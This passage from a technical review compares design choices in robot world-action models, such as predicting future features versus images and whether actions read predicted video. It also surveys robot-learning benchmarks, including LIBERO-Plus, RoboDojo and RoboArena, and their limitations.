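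The source of the video also affects how much money a method could save. LAPA's best real-robot result and much of ReLAP's pretraining still relied on costly teleoperated recordings. V-JEPA 2 comes closer to the hope behind Orca, because its encoder learned from existing video. *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026) goes further by using action-free video to pretrain the part that produces actions as well. All the robot systems here, including this one, needed labelled demonstrations to control a robot, whether they received them before, alongside or after the action-free video.

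## Controlled comparisons of what a robot model should predict

The systems in those experiments differ in network, data and training, so a gap between two scores rarely shows which difference caused it. In five studies from autumn 2026, researchers changed one design choice at a time. They compared predicting future images with predicting future features, tried different ways of shaping the state, and tested whether a robot needs the model's prediction when it acts.

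### Fast-WAM and ImageWAM

All five studies use a world-action model called Fast-WAM as a baseline or a starting point. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, joined Wan2.2, a video generator with five billion parameters, to an action expert with one billion. Both parts learn by flow matching. Training takes a clean target $y$, which is either a chunk of commands or the coming video, and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

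$$y_\tau = (1-\tau)\,y + \tau\,\epsilon.$$

The network learns to predict $\epsilon - y$, the direction from the clean target to the noise. To generate an output, it starts from pure noise at $\tau = 1$ and works back to $\tau = 0$, here in ten steps. The video part works on compressed frames. A variational autoencoder (VAE) turns the frames into a smaller grid of numbers and can reconstruct them from that grid.

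During training, the commands and the future frames both draw on features of the current frame. An attention mask, which controls what information each part of the network can use, keeps the commands from drawing on the future frames. The robot can therefore act without generating the video. Choosing a chunk of commands takes 190 milliseconds, compared with 810 for a version that generates the video first.

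Skipping video generation did not seem to reduce success. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated set of 50 tasks for two-armed robots, Fast-WAM succeeded in 91.8 percent of trials, and the version that generates video first succeeded in 91.3 percent. Without the video loss in training, success fell to 83.8 percent. Yuan and colleagues concluded that video prediction is useful mainly during training, but they tested their models on tasks that the training data covered.

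*ImageWAM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the video generator with an image-editing model, which has learned to change a picture according to a written instruction. ImageWAM learns to predict only the frame at the end of the movement. When the robot acts, the editing network runs once, without finishing the picture. This takes about a quarter as long as generating video.

### Future features or future images

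Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, asked whether these models need to generate images even in training. They kept each baseline's network, demonstrations, optimiser, training length and procedure for acting, and changed only the loss on future frames. In their version, the Just Action Model (JAM), a small extra network tries to predict features of the future frames from features of the current one. A frozen encoder supplies the right answers. The loss is

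$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{future}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{k,\,n}\left(1 - \frac{\hat{g}_{k,n}\cdot g_{k,n}}{\lVert \hat{g}_{k,n}\rVert\,\lVert g_{k,n}\rVert}\right),$$

where $g_{k,n}$ is the encoder's list of features for patch $n$ of the image at time position $k$, and $\hat{g}_{k,n}$ is the prediction. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, so a perfect prediction has zero loss. After training, the developers discard the encoder and the extra network, and the robot runs the same network as the baseline.

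The differences were clearest on LIBERO-Plus, the altered version of the LIBERO tasks:

| What the model predicts in training, besides commands | Success with Fast-WAM's network | Success with ImageWAM's network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.55% | 61.35% |
| Future images (the baselines) | 55.31% | 65.27% |
| Features of the present frame | 44.62% | 69.65% |
| Future features from a copy of the pretrained network | 55.58% | 79.95% |
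| Future features from a random network | 58.63% | 72.51% |
| Future features from the VAE | 64.54% | 76.43% |

Predicting future targets scored 10 to 11 points higher than predicting present ones in both networks. A model can work out features of the present frame from its input without learning anything about what will happen next. In Fast-WAM's network, predicting present features was no better than predicting nothing.

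The gains of 9.2 and 14.7 points are weaker evidence for predicting features instead of images than they appear. In Fast-WAM's network, predicting features from the pretrained generator scored only 0.3 points higher than generating video. The large gain came from predicting VAE features, but Fast-WAM's own video loss also generates the VAE's compressed frames, so the two versions predict nearly the same thing in different ways. Fast-WAM removes noise from the future frames in a separate part of the sequence, while JAM trains the current frame's features, which the action expert reads, to contain information about the future. This difference in training is a more likely cause of the gain than a better target.

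Yu and colleagues also picked the best target for each network by its score on the test tasks, which favours JAM slightly. The gains are too large for this to explain, with 95% intervals of 6.8 to 11.7 points and 12.2 to 17.1 points. Repeated training runs of JAM differed by less than a point. On RoboTwin, though, JAM gained only 0.2 points with Fast-WAM's network and 0.9 with ImageWAM's. All these tests were in simulation.

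The kind of robustness JAM improved also depended on the network. With Fast-WAM's network, JAM helped most when the robot started in an unusual pose, raising success from 50.3 to 68.0 percent, and hardly helped when the camera moved. With ImageWAM's network, it raised success with a moved camera from 57.9 to 83.8 percent but did worse with unusual starting poses.

A further test replaced pretrained weights with random ones, either in the network that controls the robot or in the frozen encoder that supplies the targets. On the ordinary LIBERO tasks, success rates with Fast-WAM's network were:

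| Network that controls the robot | Pretrained encoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 97.45% | 97.65% |
| Random | 71.15% | 84.40% |

A random encoder works because it is fixed. It turns the same frame into the same numbers every time, so predicting those numbers still requires some knowledge of what the frame will show. The prediction network, however, performs much worse without pretraining. A randomly initialized prediction network also did worse with the pretrained encoder than with the random one, for no obvious reason.

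The starting network also mattered more than the target in another comparison. Qwen3.5-2B, a vision-language model with two billion parameters, scored 77.03 percent on LIBERO-Plus after learning only to predict commands, which is higher than any version of Fast-WAM's network in the first table. Adding future features as a target raised the score to 81.14 percent. The networks differ in design as well as pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show that learning from language and pictures is better than learning from video.

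JAM's clearest practical advantage is that each training example takes 73 percent less computation than in Fast-WAM, if developers compute the target features once and store them.

### Which loss should shape the state

JAM's target features stay fixed throughout training. In *Rethinking Representations for World-Action Modeling*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how to choose target features and whether training should change them. For these comparisons, they trained every model for one pass over the same 27,500 RoboTwin demonstrations, then tested it on each task 100 times in ordinary scenes and 100 times in scenes with random changes.

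The first comparison removed the video pretraining from Fast-WAM. Success fell from 87.78 to 66.10 percent in ordinary scenes and from 86.43 to 62.32 percent in randomised ones. This is close to the test needed to support Orca's claim, since only the pretraining differed. However, the video network without pretraining started from scratch, and one pretrained on still images might have lost much less.

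Without video pretraining, predicting image features made up for much of the lost performance. A model that predicted features from DINOv3, a newer version of the image encoder DINOv2, beat one that predicted VAE features by 4.90 points in ordinary scenes and 9.22 in randomised ones. The VAE features allowed more faithful image reconstruction, with a structural similarity of 0.91 compared with 0.70, so reconstruction quality was a poor guide to control performance. Fast-WAM has six billion parameters and Jiang and colleagues' own model has about 3.6 billion, so the features may not fully explain the difference in their results.

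How the developers used the features mattered even more than which encoder they chose. Rescaling the DINOv3 features, training more often at high noise levels and combining features from several layers of the encoder raised average success by 12.2 points. One kind of feature may therefore score poorly only because the developers used it badly.

The finished model, ReWAM, compresses the features of two successive frames into a smaller state $z$. Write $\phi$ for the weights of this compressor. ReWAM has one loss for predicting commands and another for predicting future states, but only the first can change the compressor:

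$$\Delta\phi = -\eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}}{\partial z_0}\,\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial \phi}.$$

In this simplified form, $\Delta\phi$ is the change to the weights in one training step, $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and $z_0$ is the present state. The next-state loss doesn't appear in the formula. It still trains the part of the network that predicts future states, but it can't redefine the state to make prediction easier. Jiang and colleagues compared this rule with several alternatives:

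| How the compressor gets its weights | Ordinary scenes | Randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Random and fixed | 86.76% | 85.94% |
| Learns to reconstruct images, then frozen | 71.04% | 70.48% |
| Learns to reconstruct DINOv3 features, then frozen | 85.58% | 86.08% |
| Action loss and next-state loss, which can also change the target states | 79.40% | 77.40% |
| Action loss and next-state loss, which can change only the present state | 84.32% | 82.90% |
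| Action loss alone | 90.70% | 89.12% |

If the next-state loss can change the target states, it can fall because those states become less informative. This is a milder form of the collapse that JEPA training has to avoid. Preventing the loss from changing the targets helped, but average success was still 6.3 points lower than with the action loss alone.

These results suggest that a state learned without actions may not be enough for a robot. Information that helps predict the next frame may be irrelevant to choosing the right command, as with the shadow and the cup. In ReWAM, the best state came from training on commands, a signal that Orca's base model reportedly doesn't have.

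The challenge is limited, however. Everything in ReWAM's state comes from a frozen DINOv3 encoder that was itself trained without actions, and the action loss adjusts only the compressor on top. The compressor trained with that loss beat a random one by 3 to 4 points. The next-state loss might also do less harm if a slowly updated copy of the compressor supplied the targets, as in V-JEPA 2, but the comparison doesn't include this setup. And a compressor trained on the commands for 50 tasks might discard information that a new task requires. The safest reading is that developers should let labelled demonstrations adjust the state when they adapt a model to a robot, not that action-free pretraining is a mistake.

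Adding next-state prediction raised success even for a controller built on unprepared DINOv3 features, by 2.60 percentage points in ordinary scenes and 2.99 in randomised ones. After training on the same 600 hours of robot demonstrations, ReWAM succeeded in 55 of 60 trials on a real two-armed robot and Fast-WAM in 48. The 95% interval for the difference in their success rates is about −1 to 24 percentage points.

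### Using the prediction while acting

Fast-WAM and JAM predict the future only during training. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this hurts performance on unfamiliar tasks. It compared two models that had the same video generator, action expert, demonstrations and training length, and differed only in the attention mask. In one model, the action expert could attend to the future frames as the network generated them, while in the other, which is Fast-WAM, it couldn't.

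| Test | Commands can read the predicted future | Commands cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar LIBERO tasks | 97.75% | 96.85% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 67.72% | 53.75% |
| Familiar tasks, 10 demonstrations each | 96.95% | 88.50% |
| Held-out tasks, no video | 6.25% | 2.10% |
| Held-out tasks, action-free video | 69.90% | 5.90% |

The two models performed nearly equally on familiar tasks, as Yuan and colleagues had found, and differed most on held-out tasks. LIBERO has four groups of ten tasks. Zhou and colleagues withheld each group in turn and trained the model to produce commands for the other three. They gave recordings of the withheld group, without commands, only to the model's video part.

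The video part could then predict what the new task should look like. The action expert had already learned from other tasks how to turn a predicted movement into commands, much like an inverse dynamics model. DreamZero learned new tasks from a few minutes of video in a similar way. In Fast-WAM, the extra video could affect the commands only by changing the features of the current frame, which was far from enough.

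This is strong evidence that action-free video can teach a robot new tasks, but the conditions were easy. The video came from the same simulated tasks as the test, so the model didn't have to translate a person's hand movements into a gripper's. Success rates also varied, from about 95 percent on the groups that vary the position or type of object to 57.6 percent on the group that varies the goal and 31.8 percent on long tasks.

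A video prediction can be useful before it is finished. Zhou and colleagues stopped video generation after one pass in the model whose commands have access to the future frames. In that pass, the future frames fed into the network are pure noise, yet on one group of tasks the model still beat Fast-WAM by 89.8 points in the test with action-free video. Running the other nine passes added at most 0.8 points. The noise contains no information about the scene, so the useful information must be in the features the network computes when it begins to predict.

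The paper's own model, Simple-WAM, therefore makes only this one pass, and half of its training examples use pure noise to train it more for that pass. It scored 79.5 percent on LIBERO-Plus and 73.6 percent on held-out tasks with action-free video. It needs 75 milliseconds for each chunk of commands, compared with 287 for full generation and 62 for Fast-WAM. On a real two-armed robot, after training on action-free video of a new sorting task, it completed 87.8 percent of the steps on average. The model with full generation completed 68.9 percent and Fast-WAM 10.0 percent.

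In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap with different data. They used the DROID recordings to train Fast-WAM and a model that generates the future first, then tested both in places that weren't in the data. In simulation, Fast-WAM succeeded in 9.2 percent of trials and the other model in 96.7 percent. On a real Franka arm, the figures were 13.3 and 80.0 percent, from 60 trials each. Fast-WAM sometimes picked up the wrong object or gave up after a missed grasp. Two research groups now agree that a model can skip generating the future on familiar tasks but often not on unfamiliar ones.

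In Kapoor and colleagues' tests, the single pass over noise worked on altered LIBERO tasks but succeeded in less than 3 percent of trials in the DROID simulation. They attribute the difference to the many possible futures that can follow one frame. For example, a hand above two cups might reach for either. If a random sample of noise corresponds to reaching for the left cup while the demonstration shows the right one, training pairs the commands with the wrong future. This seldom matters in LIBERO because its demonstrations are so uniform. By one measure, randomly generated futures differed from the demonstrated ones more than ten times as much in DROID as in LIBERO.

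iWAM learns to run the generator in both directions. During training, it works back from the demonstrated future to the noise that would have produced it, and the action expert learns from features computed from that noise. The robot then needs only one pass from random noise when it acts. iWAM succeeded in 93.3 percent of the simulated DROID trials. Simple-WAM's action expert also trains on partly noised copies of the demonstrated future, but Simple-WAM was tested on much more uniform data, so it is unclear whether it would fail on DROID.

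### Structures, states and objectives

*What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang et al., 2026), a study led by researchers at Samsung, made the broadest comparison. It varied the links between video and commands, the features that describe the state, and the training objectives. Within each comparison, the researchers kept the base model fixed and trained every version separately under matched settings. They tested familiar conditions on RoboCasa-GR1, a set of 24 two-handed tasks for a simulated humanoid, and altered conditions on LIBERO-Plus.

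The links formed six causal structures. The model could predict video and commands independently, derive the commands from the video, derive the video from the commands, let each influence the other, generate both together, or alternate between them in time order. Two pairs of these structures isolate the effect of letting the model use the predicted video when it predicts commands. Using the video raised success on LIBERO-Plus by 16.14 points in one pair and 14.93 in the other, close to the 13.97 points that Zhou and colleagues found. On RoboCasa-GR1, it lowered success by 2.33 and 4.00 points.

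That small loss may not come from familiarity. The two tests differ in their robots as well as their conditions, and Zhou and colleagues found a gain of 0.9 points on the familiar LIBERO tasks.

To test which information in the predicted video affects the commands, Tang and colleagues altered the video inside trained models. Mixing in noise changed the commands by less than 1 percent and hardly affected success. Swapping the order of the two future time slots cut success on LIBERO-Plus by 24 to 32 points. The order of events therefore seems to matter much more than their exact appearance, which fits Simple-WAM's success without a finished video. However, some of the drop may occur simply because flow-matching models routinely train on noisy inputs but never on frames in the wrong order.

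The study also compared eight ways of describing the state. Five encoders, including V-JEPA and a video VAE, process several frames together, and the other three, including DINOv3, process each frame separately. The multi-frame encoders did better on RoboCasa-GR1, while the single-frame encoders did better on LIBERO-Plus, especially with sensor noise or a moved camera. Tang and colleagues also replaced input frames with earlier ones from the same recording, which hurt the models with multi-frame encoders more. Features that contain motion information can therefore reduce performance when the encoder stays frozen and conditions change.

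The four objectives were to imitate the demonstrated commands, to infer commands from the future state (inverse dynamics), to predict the future state given the commands (forward dynamics), and to predict the future state without the commands but with the written instruction (action-free next-state prediction). On LIBERO-Plus, adding this last objective to imitation raised success from 77.96 to 81.22 percent. Adding forward dynamics raised success only slightly, and adding inverse dynamics slightly lowered it.

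Training with all four objectives from the start was 4.04 points worse than training with only imitation and next-state prediction. When the researchers added the two dynamics objectives only for the last fifth of training, success reached 83.15 percent. This supports learning to predict first and learning what actions do later, although the model in this experiment also learned commands throughout training.

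On RoboCasa-GR1, imitation alone did best. Other studies found that predicting the future helps on familiar tasks too. For example, removing the video loss lowered Fast-WAM's score on RoboTwin by 8.0 points, and Yu and colleagues measured a drop of 1.75 points on LIBERO. The RoboCasa-GR1 result may therefore depend on that robot or on the base model.

Tang and colleagues also checked their main results on DROID recordings of tasks they kept out of training. Adding next-state prediction to imitation reduced the squared error in predicted commands by about 9 percent. No robot carried out the commands, so it is unclear how much the lower error would raise success rates.

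### Do JAM and Simple-WAM disagree?

Yu and colleagues report that JAM improves control without generating a future at any stage, while Zhou and colleagues say future modelling is required when the robot acts. The two claims need not conflict, because the experiments test different things. JAM changes what a model learns to predict, and neither it nor the baselines Yu and colleagues ran generate a future when acting. Zhou and colleagues' Simple-WAM comparison keeps the training target fixed and changes what the action expert can read.

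Both groups tested Fast-WAM on LIBERO-Plus, which helps in comparing their results, though their protocols differ somewhat. Yu and colleagues drew a fixed sample of 1,506 altered tasks, 15 percent of the total, and tried each once. Zhou and colleagues followed the official scoring procedure, which weights the seven kinds of change by their number of tasks, and don't mention taking a sample. Both groups trained for 20,000 steps on the ordinary LIBERO demonstrations.

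Fast-WAM scored 55.3 percent in the JAM study and 53.8 percent in the Simple-WAM study. With 1,506 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the overall scores agree. Scores for particular kinds of change agree less well. With altered lighting, Fast-WAM scored 87.6 percent in one study and 77.5 percent in the other. It is reasonable to compare overall scores across the two studies if the differences are large, but not scores for single categories.

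On that basis, JAM's better training target raised the score of Fast-WAM's network by 9.2 points, while conditioning the commands on the predicted future raised it by 14.0. Better training can therefore recover perhaps two thirds of what Fast-WAM loses by not using the predicted future. With ImageWAM's network, JAM scored 79.95 percent without using a predicted future, about the same as Simple-WAM's 79.5. A robot can therefore cope well with altered scenes without a predicted future if it has a suitable network and training target.

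The claim that it does need one is much stronger for tasks it has seen only in action-free video, but Yu and colleagues didn't test such tasks. JAM could in principle learn from such video, since its future loss doesn't use commands. But Fast-WAM's video loss can also change the features that its action expert uses, and Fast-WAM succeeded in only 5.9 percent of trials. The two improvements can also be combined, and a model with both might do better than a model with only one.

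### What applies to a next-state model

All five studies train models on demonstrations that include commands, and in most of their comparisons the future frames come from those same demonstrations. Orca's base model reportedly learns to predict without any commands, so only some of the findings apply to it.

The benefit of pretraining applies most directly to Orca. Fast-WAM's video generator learned how scenes change before it learned any robot commands, and removing that pretraining lowered its RoboTwin score by more than 20 points. The advantage of predicting future targets rather than present ones should also apply, because a base model can copy features of the present frame as easily as a robot controller can. But JAM's targets were at most 32 commands ahead, so its results give little evidence about whether a base model should predict a fraction of a second ahead or several seconds.

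Simple-WAM's results are relevant to how BAAI connected Orca to a robot, which is still unknown. If the action module uses Orca's predicted next state, training Orca on more video without action labels could teach the robot new tasks. If the module uses only features of the present frame, the same training might improve Orca's predictions but barely change the robot's behaviour.

ReWAM's rule can't apply to a base model trained without action labels, since there is no action loss to shape the state. BAAI could use it only during adaptation, for example by training a small compressor on top of Orca's features. JAM's ranking of targets doesn't transfer well either, because VAE features were best for one network and the pretrained model's features for the other, and both networks had already finished their main pretraining. Choosing between images and features for a base model would require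 pretraining the same network on the same action-free video with each target, then adapting both versions with the same demonstrations, which none of the five studies did.

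## Shared benchmarks and independent robot tests

Developers who test their own model choose the tasks, the rival systems and the rules for success. A shared benchmark fixes the tasks and scoring for everyone, which makes it easier to compare models and harder to leave out the tasks a model fails. Developers often run these benchmarks and publish the scores themselves, so the results aren't necessarily independent.

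| Benchmark | Robot | Demonstrations for training | Who usually runs the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus | One simulated arm | LIBERO's own, from the same simulator | Developers, or researchers comparing models |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | Simulated two-armed robot | The benchmark's own, from the same simulator | Developers, or researchers comparing models |
| RoboDojo | Simulated two-armed robot and three real ones | The benchmark's own, 100 for most tasks | The organisers, for verified results |
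| RoboArena | Real Franka arm | None for the test tasks, though many entrants train on DROID | Volunteers at several institutions |

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for 30 models on its benchmark, but not for Orca. The results date from 3 July 2026, the month BAAI released Orca, so its absence means little. It is unclear whether anyone has since entered Orca in any of these tests.

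### LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus

Recent models often succeed in more than 95 percent of trials on LIBERO's 40 tasks. To find out how much those scores depend on familiar conditions, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one kind of condition at a time and tested ten VLAs, including several versions of OpenVLA. The last column averages the falls in their results:

| What changes | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | Average fall, ten models |
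|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% | – |
| View from the external camera | 59.7% | 15.8% | 62 points |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 60 points |
| Image noise, such as blur | 76.7% | 79.4% | 40 points |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 30 points |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 30 points |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 25 points |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 78.5% | 23 points |

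The fairly small drop in success for reworded instructions is misleading because some models barely used the instructions. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one. When Fei and colleagues told models to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the usual alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot still tended to go for the soup. Several models also coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target object was moved. They had apparently learned which movement goes with a familiar scene, but not much about the object.

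Robustness also depends on the robot's cameras. When the external camera was moved, the version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera succeeded in 59.7 percent of trials, compared with 16.8 percent for the version without one.

Newer models can do better on LIBERO-Plus. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA called ABot-M0 on LIBERO and ran it on LIBERO-Plus without retraining. Its success rate fell from 96.75 percent on LIBERO to 80.03 percent on LIBERO-Plus.

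Two papers can report very different LIBERO-Plus scores for what looks like the same model. With the camera moved, π0 scores 15.8 percent in Fei and colleagues' results and 79.6 percent in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026). The two groups probably trained or set up π0 differently. Scores on a shared benchmark are comparable only if the training and set-up also match.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) added faults inside the robot, such as delayed commands and wrong position readings, bringing the total to 22 kinds of change. Seven VLAs that scored between 79 and 97 percent under normal conditions fell to between 40 and 63 percent. Two of them, GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA, had tied at exactly 95 percent but fell to 57.4 and 49.7 percent with the changes.

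### The same models on RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboDojo

The gap between RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboDojo is much larger. Jiang and colleagues report success rates on both benchmarks for several models, including their own ReWAM:

| Model | Pretraining on robot data | RoboTwin 2.0 | RoboDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Yes | 62.2% | 1.53% |
| π0.5 | Yes | 79.8% | 6.91% |
| Fast-WAM | No | 91.8% | 2.03% |
| Fast-WAM | 600 hours | – | 6.80% |
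| AHA-WAM | No | 92.8% | 2.39% |
| ReWAM | No | 93.6% | 5.82% |
| ReWAM | 600 hours | – | 8.28% |

ReWAM's 93.6 percent on RoboTwin should be compared with 5.82 percent on RoboDojo, since the 8.28 percent came after extra pretraining. Both benchmarks use the same ARX5 arms, as *GreenWAM* (2026) points out, so the robot doesn't explain the gap, but the tasks and training data differ. For RoboTwin, Jiang and colleagues trained on 550 demonstrations per task, most of them in randomised scenes. RoboDojo provides 100 demonstrations per task, in standard scenes, for 34 of its 42 simulated tasks and none for the other eight. It adds only 100 recordings of simple movements in varied scenes.

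The models also rank differently. Fast-WAM beats π0.5 by 12 points on RoboTwin but succeeds less than a third as often on RoboDojo. After 600 hours of pretraining on robot demonstrations, it almost catches up. Robot pretraining seems to matter more when each task has few demonstrations, so a test like RoboDojo should reveal more about the value of a base model like Orca's. But Fast-WAM had already learned from large amounts of video when it scored 2.03 percent, and its improvement came from robot data, which is a reason for caution about what video alone can provide.

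### RoboDojo's five categories

RoboDojo groups its simulated tasks by the ability they are meant to test:

| Category | Tasks | What makes them hard | Best model, July 2026 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 12 | Half the trials change the objects, lighting, background and clutter | 9.33% | 87.83% |
| Memory | 6 | The robot must use something it saw earlier, such as an object that has left on a conveyor belt | 12.11% | 74.33% |
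| Precision | 8 | Small errors cause failure, as when inserting tubes into narrow holes | 12.00% | 64.00% |
| Long-horizon | 8 | Each task has several dependent steps | 14.92% | 74.25% |
| Open | 8 | The goals are new, although the required skills appear in the training data | 1.67% | 79.75% |

The experts controlled the simulated robot with virtual-reality equipment. With each category weighted equally, the best model, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, had a success rate of 8.80 percent, compared with 76.03 percent for the experts. Changing the scene hurt performance especially badly. On the generalization tasks, the same model earned 21.98 out of 100 points for progress in standard scenes but only 1.57 in randomised ones.

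The models often failed to detect their own mistakes. In a key-insertion task, many continued with the insertion after failing to pass the key between the robot's hands or line it up.

A match on easy tasks is weak evidence of a match on hard ones because small weaknesses add up. Suppose one controller completes each step of a task with a probability of 99 percent and another with 95 percent. They succeed 98 and 90 percent of the time on a two-step task, a difference that a short test could easily fail to detect, but 82 and 36 percent of the time on a twenty-step task.

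Matching another system on a hard test can also mean little if both nearly always fail. ACT, the small network from Cowling's study, succeeded in 0.32 percent of RoboDojo trials, even though the organisers trained a separate copy for each task. If Orca matched that kind of specialist on RoboDojo, it would fail almost every trial.

### RoboDojo since July

Scores have risen quickly. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* reports that PatchWAM, a world-action model, reached 23.60 percent in September. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra scored 22.5 percent without any robot training, by looking at camera images and choosing one gripper position at a time. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) notes that this score beat every pretrained robot model then on the leaderboard, although GPT-6 Astra almost never succeeded at precision tasks.

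*Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of 210 trials in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded 76.2 percent of the time when it could move objects directly and 22.5 percent of the time when it had to use a robot arm. With the arm, it usually chose the right object and destination, but the gripper missed by a few millimetres or dropped the object. Orca could have the same problem if a separate component moves the arm.

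Auriga gives GPT-6 Astra tools for measuring distances, previewing movements and stopping when something goes wrong. It raised the success rate to 57.7 percent across all 42 tasks, with one attempt per trial and no practice on a task beforehand. The developers improved the tools over 13 rounds while tracking RoboDojo scores, so the final score may be somewhat inflated. But the same version succeeded in 73.2 percent of trials on another benchmark, RoboCasa365, which suggests the tools are useful beyond RoboDojo.

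In *PyRUA-REAL*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) report a success rate between 84 and 85 percent, higher than the human experts'. Their coding agents write a program for a task, run it, study the failures and revise it. Success after revision differs from success at the first attempt, so the score shouldn't be compared directly with Auriga's.

*HexaShell* (2026) adds that leaderboard entries follow RoboDojo's official procedure, while papers run their own trials, often on only some of the tasks. Some agents on the leaderboard also direct a learned robot model instead of controlling the robot by themselves. If Orca were part of such a system, the system's score would partly reflect the agent's abilities.

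### RoboDojo on real robots

RoboDojo also has 18 tasks for three real two-armed robots. Each model gets ten trials per task, and three people score the recordings without knowing which model they are watching. In July π0.5 had the highest success rate of ten models, at 12.8 percent, while human operators succeeded every time.

The simulated results were only a rough guide to the real ones. InternVLA-A1 succeeded in 1.08 percent of simulated trials but came second on real robots, with 7.2 percent. X-VLA's success rate was 6.52 percent in simulation and 3.3 percent on real robots. The simulated and real tasks differ, though, so these figures don't measure how much performance a model loses when it moves from a simulator to hardware.

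By November a newer model had reached 33.9 percent, according to *SLA* (2026). The model succeeded in every trial of a task that involved storing an object in a safe, but in none of the trials of making bread.

A non-profit foundation maintains the leaderboard, and the organisers do not let companies run or fund the official tests. To have a result verified, developers must use the official testing system, pass a check on hidden scene layouts and release their model and code. Outsiders can then repeat the test.

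The RoboDojo team (Chen and colleagues) trained the models for the July results themselves. They had less reason than a developer to favour one model, but they had to learn how to train 30 different systems, so some low scores may reflect poor training settings.

### How RoboArena turns pairs into a ranking

RoboArena lets evaluators choose their own tasks instead of following a fixed list. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) set it up at seven institutions that had the same type of Franka arm as the DROID project. An evaluator arranges a scene and writes an instruction, and a central server picks two models at random and hides their names. The evaluator runs one after the other from closely matched starting positions, scores each one's progress from 0 to 100, and records which did better.

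The 2025 study covered seven models and 612 of these paired comparisons. To check the resulting ranking, evaluators also ran the other five models on each task, for a total of 4,284 runs.

The usual way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each robot model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

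A computer then finds the abilities that make the recorded preferences most likely. If A beats B in 75 percent of comparisons, their abilities differ by about 1.1. If B also beats C 75 percent of the time, A should be about 2.2 above C and win 90 percent of their comparisons, even if A and C have never been compared directly. Elo ratings, which come from chess, work similarly but change after each result.

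This reasoning assumes that all comparisons take place under similar conditions, but RoboArena's evaluators choose their own tasks. If a task is so hard that both models fail, the result says little about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore sort the comparisons into types of task, $t$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_t \nu_t\,\sigma(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t)\,\bigl[1 - \sigma(\theta_B + \psi_{B,t} - \tau_t)\bigr].$$

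Here $\nu_t$ is the share of comparisons that belong to type $t$, $\tau_t$ is the difficulty of that type, and $\psi_{A,t}$ measures how well A suits it. Each product can be read as the chance that A succeeds at the task and B fails. The computer estimates all these numbers from the preferences, so nobody has to label the tasks.

RoboArena's ranking agreed better with the full set of runs than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per model did. About 100 paired comparisons were enough for a good ranking. However, the check somewhat favours RoboArena, because the full set includes its paired runs and uses the same scenes.

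### RoboArena's standings and weaknesses

RoboArena's standings change as results come in. In June 2026, *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* described a VLA from the Chinese company Spirit as competing for first place, though its score was based on few comparisons. DreamZero and other world-action models were also near the top.

A high ranking on RoboArena doesn't guarantee success on other benchmarks. Spirit v1.5 succeeded in only 0.6 percent of RoboDojo's real-world trials, although the version tested may not be the one that did well on RoboArena. RoboDojo also uses different robots and requires further training on its own demonstrations.

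That same month Pertsch, one of RoboArena's maintainers, reported signs of manipulation in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* (2026). Some teams that volunteered as evaluators often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. If a team drops comparisons that its own model is losing, the model's rating rises. Hiding the models' names may not prevent this, since developers can host their own models and could notice when a robot connects to their server. The maintainers have changed their procedures, and the leaderboard now marks models with few comparisons.

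RoboArena provides better evidence than a simulator of how a model performs in unfamiliar real scenes, but only for one type of robot. *RoboColosseum* (2026) notes that RoboArena's open design also makes it hard to vary one factor at a time. RoboArena could show that people prefer Orca to another model, but not whether the difference comes from how Orca handles a moved camera, a new object or an unusual instruction. LIBERO-Plus is better suited to separating these factors.

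### Simulated rankings and real ones

When developers train and test a model in the same simulator, memorisation can account for a good deal of a high score, as the LIBERO-Plus results show. Nvidia argues that such a score shows only that the model has memorised the set-up. This is too strong for tests with randomised scenes, where repeating a memorised movement would often fail.

Some simulated benchmarks rank models in roughly the same order as RoboArena. Nvidia reports a strong correlation for its own benchmark, RoboLab. Nvidia's staff run all RoboLab tests, and one of its models led the leaderboard in June. *MESA* (2026) also finds broad agreement, with π0.5 and π0-FAST strongest in both its simulator and RoboArena. But when models trained on real DROID recordings ran in MESA without further training, they succeeded too rarely to rank.

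Badithela and colleagues used Ctrl-World, a video world model trained on DROID, to predict how seven RoboArena models would perform. The predictions correlated well with the real results overall, but largely because one model was much weaker than the rest. They predicted the order of the other six poorly. Simulated tests can therefore identify a weak model but may not show whether two good ones perform equally well on a real robot.
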